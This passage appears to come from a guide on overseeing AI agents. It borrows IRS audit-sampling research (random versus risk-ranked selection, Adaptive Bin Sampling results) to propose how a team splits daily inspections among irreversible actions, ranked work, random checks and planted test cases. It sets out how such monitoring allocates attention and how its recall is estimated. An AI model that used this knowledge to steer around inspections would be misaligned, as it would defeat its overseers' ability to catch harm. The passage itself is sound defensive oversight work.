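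According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the IRS's research sample shrank from about 45,000 returns in 2001 to about 4,000 because of declining resources. For tax year 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random from the whole population and chose 2,500 that were more likely to have a large tax change. The random share was 37.5%, close to the 40% in the 30/20 example. Before drawing the 1,500, the IRS grouped returns by how much they might reveal about new kinds of misreporting. A team could likewise group agent sessions that use unfamiliar tools, and still give every session some chance of inspection.

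The IRS also corrects for what its examiners miss by comparing their results, estimating what the best of them would have found, and raising the totals to match. For 2014–2016, this correction raised estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, which implies that examiners caught about half. The method cannot account for underreporting that every examiner misses. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than regular examiners did. A team could similarly give some transcripts to two reviewers with different expertise and compare what they find.

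Henderson and colleagues tested whether one set of audits could both raise money and measure the problem. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The program may reserve some audits for the highest predictions.
3. It sorts returns into bins by predicted risk. For each remaining audit, it draws a bin at random, favouring the riskier ones, and then draws a return at random from that bin.
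4. After the audits, it weights each result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection.

The experiment replayed research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each year, each method selected 600 returns from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. Bias is the average error in the estimate of misreporting, and spread is the standard deviation of that error.

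| Method | Tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Mixing in random selection reduced revenue by about 5%, which is within the margin of error. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias, which matters to an agency whose policy is to produce unbiased estimates, but its estimates varied so much that a typical one was off by about 31%. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, was about 19% when only the highest predictions were selected and 10% when a share was selected at random. For those two methods, the researchers used the model's own predictions to estimate misreporting.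 A team with no duty to produce unbiased estimates might reasonably prefer the simple random share. However, averaging over many years would reduce the spread of Adaptive Bin Sampling's estimates and would not remove the random share's bias.

The good revenue from auditing the highest predictions doesn't show that a team can do without random checks. Every method chose all its audits at random for the first two years, so even the method that picked the highest predictions started with 1,200 random results. Misreporting was also common. Almost half of the random audits found at least $200, whereas random checks on agents would find harm far less often. Because the data were historical, taxpayers could not react to the new selection methods.

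Any such system needs inspectors as well as a good formula. FedScoop reports that after staff cuts at the IRS, officials warned that fewer audits would mean less data for training the agency's selection models.

### Dividing the budget

A team with 1,000 changes and 50 inspections a day could start with the split below, and should adjust it when it sees the evidence described in the last two columns.

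| Use of inspections | Per day | Reason to increase | Reason to reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions, before they run | All, here 10 | An incident or a random check reveals permanent harm from an action that was not on the list | The team removes the permission or adds a reliable way to undo the action |
| Highest-ranked work | 22 | The last few places still prevent more harm per hour than random checks do | Those places prevent no more than random checks do |
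| Random checks on the rest | 15 | They find harm that the ranking scored low, or the agent, its tools or its codebase changes | Estimated recall stays high for months, with a narrow margin of error |
| Planted test cases | 3 | Reviewers' catch rate falls, or new reviewers join | The catch rate is steady and precise enough to use |

The team should decide which actions to always inspect based on the damage they could do, regardless of their risk scores or past record. If irreversible actions start to use up the inspection budget, a model could check them first and send the doubtful ones to a person, or the team could reduce the agent's permissions.

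The team should compare the ranked and random shares over several months. If 2% of the changes in the last five ranked places each day are harmful, inspectors who miss nothing would find one every ten days on average. But if a random check finds something serious, the team should immediately search past transcripts for the same pattern and move inspections to that kind of work until it knows how widespread the problem is.

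Planting three cases a day gives about 50 results in 17 days, enough for a rough estimate of d, the share of violations that reviewers catch. The team needs this estimate to interpret random checks that find no violations. 300 such checks imply a violation rate below 1% if reviewers catch every violation, but only below about 7% if they catch 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did.
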